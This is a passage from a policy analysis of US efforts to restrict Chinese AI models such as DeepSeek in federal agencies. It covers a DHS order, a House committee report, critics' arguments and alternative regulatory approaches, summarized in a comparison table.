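Neither bill had become law by early December. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won the November midterm elections, and Moolenaar will lose his chairmanship when they take over the House. Both bills have supporters in both parties, so the change of control will not necessarily end either effort.

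### The House joint report of November 20

A month after the notice, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the two committees began the investigation in April 2026. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

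The House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's committee found that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. In their foreword, the chairmen compared this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace the equipment.

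Three well-known companies are too few to show how common the practice is. OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers choose among many models, provides some wider evidence. Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that CNBC found Chinese models had processed more than 30 percent of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter every week since early February, and as much as 46 percent in one week. OpenRouter's customers shop around on price, so the share is probably lower among large companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The figures also cover all Chinese developers, so they do not show how much of this use was DeepSeek's.

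The chairmen warned that cheap models could become expensive once companies depended on them. Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing might restrict access to China's best models. This argument is strongest for future versions, because a company can keep running models it has already downloaded under a permissive license, such as DeepSeek's R1, whatever Beijing decides.

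The House chairmen's recommendations would go much further than the DHS order. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reported that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Their other recommendations concern identifying which models organizations run, sharing threat information and punishing companies that copy American models.

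For example, the help-desk firm that works for the Treasury could replace its DeepSeek model with one from Alibaba without breaking the current order. Under the chairmen's proposal, it would need a model from outside China for its federal work.

A ban in sensitive infrastructure would affect private companies such as power utilities and water suppliers, which the 2018 Act does not cover unless they are federal suppliers. To impose one, Congress could pass a new law, or the Commerce Department could use a separate power over foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to ban the sale of Kaspersky software in the United States.

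No finding or group of recommendations in the report has a heading about the DHS order, and the foreword instead cites the September advisory on distillation. The report reads more as a case for the next set of rules than as a review of the order.

### Critics of the order

The critics named in the October coverage were Chinese and spoke to the Global Times, and one works for a Commerce Ministry research institute. They are not neutral, but their arguments deserve an answer.

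Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said the order would substantially raise what agencies and contractors pay for AI. This could be true for a contractor that built a product on a DeepSeek model and has to replace it. It is probably an exaggeration for the government as a whole, because civilian agencies are not known to have used DeepSeek much. However, CAISI's April tests and the House committees' findings both suggest that Ma has a point about price.

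Ma also thought Washington could block DeepSeek inside federal agencies but not stop its spread, because anyone can download the models. He is right about the spread, but DHS issued the order to protect agencies' systems, and the order can do that even if DeepSeek gains millions of users elsewhere. His criticism applies more to Moolenaar's wider aims than to the order.

**Harm to American industry.** Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, said that similar restrictions had damaged American innovation and competitiveness. In support, the Global Times cited Intel, which asked for an exception to a US ban on foreign-made advanced robotics because it had no proven domestic alternative and replacing its machines would take years. An agency would have a much easier time replacing DeepSeek because it can choose among many other language models. Intel's situation is more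 comparable to that of an agency that has built a complicated system around DeepSeek's weights, but no such case is publicly known.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry's institute, argued that the order denies American users a choice and could push them toward riskier tools, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The order does not affect private users, and the government, like any other customer, may decide what its own staff use at work. Zhou's point about riskier tools is stronger, because an agency that replaced a DeepSeek model on a closed server with another Chinese company's hosted service would obey the order but expose more of its data.

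Moolenaar praised the order, but his position implies the opposite criticism, that it is too narrow. The best reply is that the 2018 Act applies to one supplier at a time, so Mullin could not have used it to ban every Chinese model at once.

### Banning one company or a class of models

One advantage of banning a single company is that officials must produce evidence about it. DeepSeek could challenge the claims in a reply or in court, and agencies know which name to look for. But Chinese companies release strong new models every few months, and the Council has no deadline for evaluating each one. Users might have switched to another developer by the time an order appeared.

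A ban by country would solve that problem and follow more naturally from DHS's argument about Chinese law, but a model can have several national origins. DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Meta's Llama, and the American company Perplexity built R1 1776 on DeepSeek's R1. Officials would have to decide how much retraining changes a model's nationality, and companies would have reason to hide that they had built on a Chinese model.

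Another option is to regulate how agencies use a model, whoever made it. For example, the government could forbid any service that sends prompts to a country whose authorities can demand them, allow downloaded models on closed servers, and require tests for hijacking before any model handles email or runs programs. Such rules would match the evidence on security more closely, but small agencies would find them the hardest to apply.

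The table compares the results for five products. The last column is based on the example rules above, which are not in either bill.

| Product at a civilian agency | DHS order | S. 765 | No Adversarial AI Act | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| DeepSeek's weights on a closed server | Probably banned | Unclear | Banned | Allowed |
| Another Chinese company's service, hosted in China | Not covered | Not covered | Banned | Banned |
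| American tool that runs a Qwen model in the US to summarize documents | Not covered | Not covered | Probably banned | Allowed if the supplier keeps prompts in the US |
| American model that reads and answers email | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed only after testing |

The government could combine these approaches. It could ban hosted services from listed countries, because no test of a model can show what a foreign government will do with data on its territory. It could ban downloaded models by default and let a central office such as CAISI approve particular versions for particular uses. A small agency would only need to check the approved list, while the Energy Department's laboratories could still ask to run a Chinese model on a closed server.

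This would require more testing than the government has published. Approval would also have to apply to an exact set of weights, since a supplier could retrain a model after CAISI tested it.
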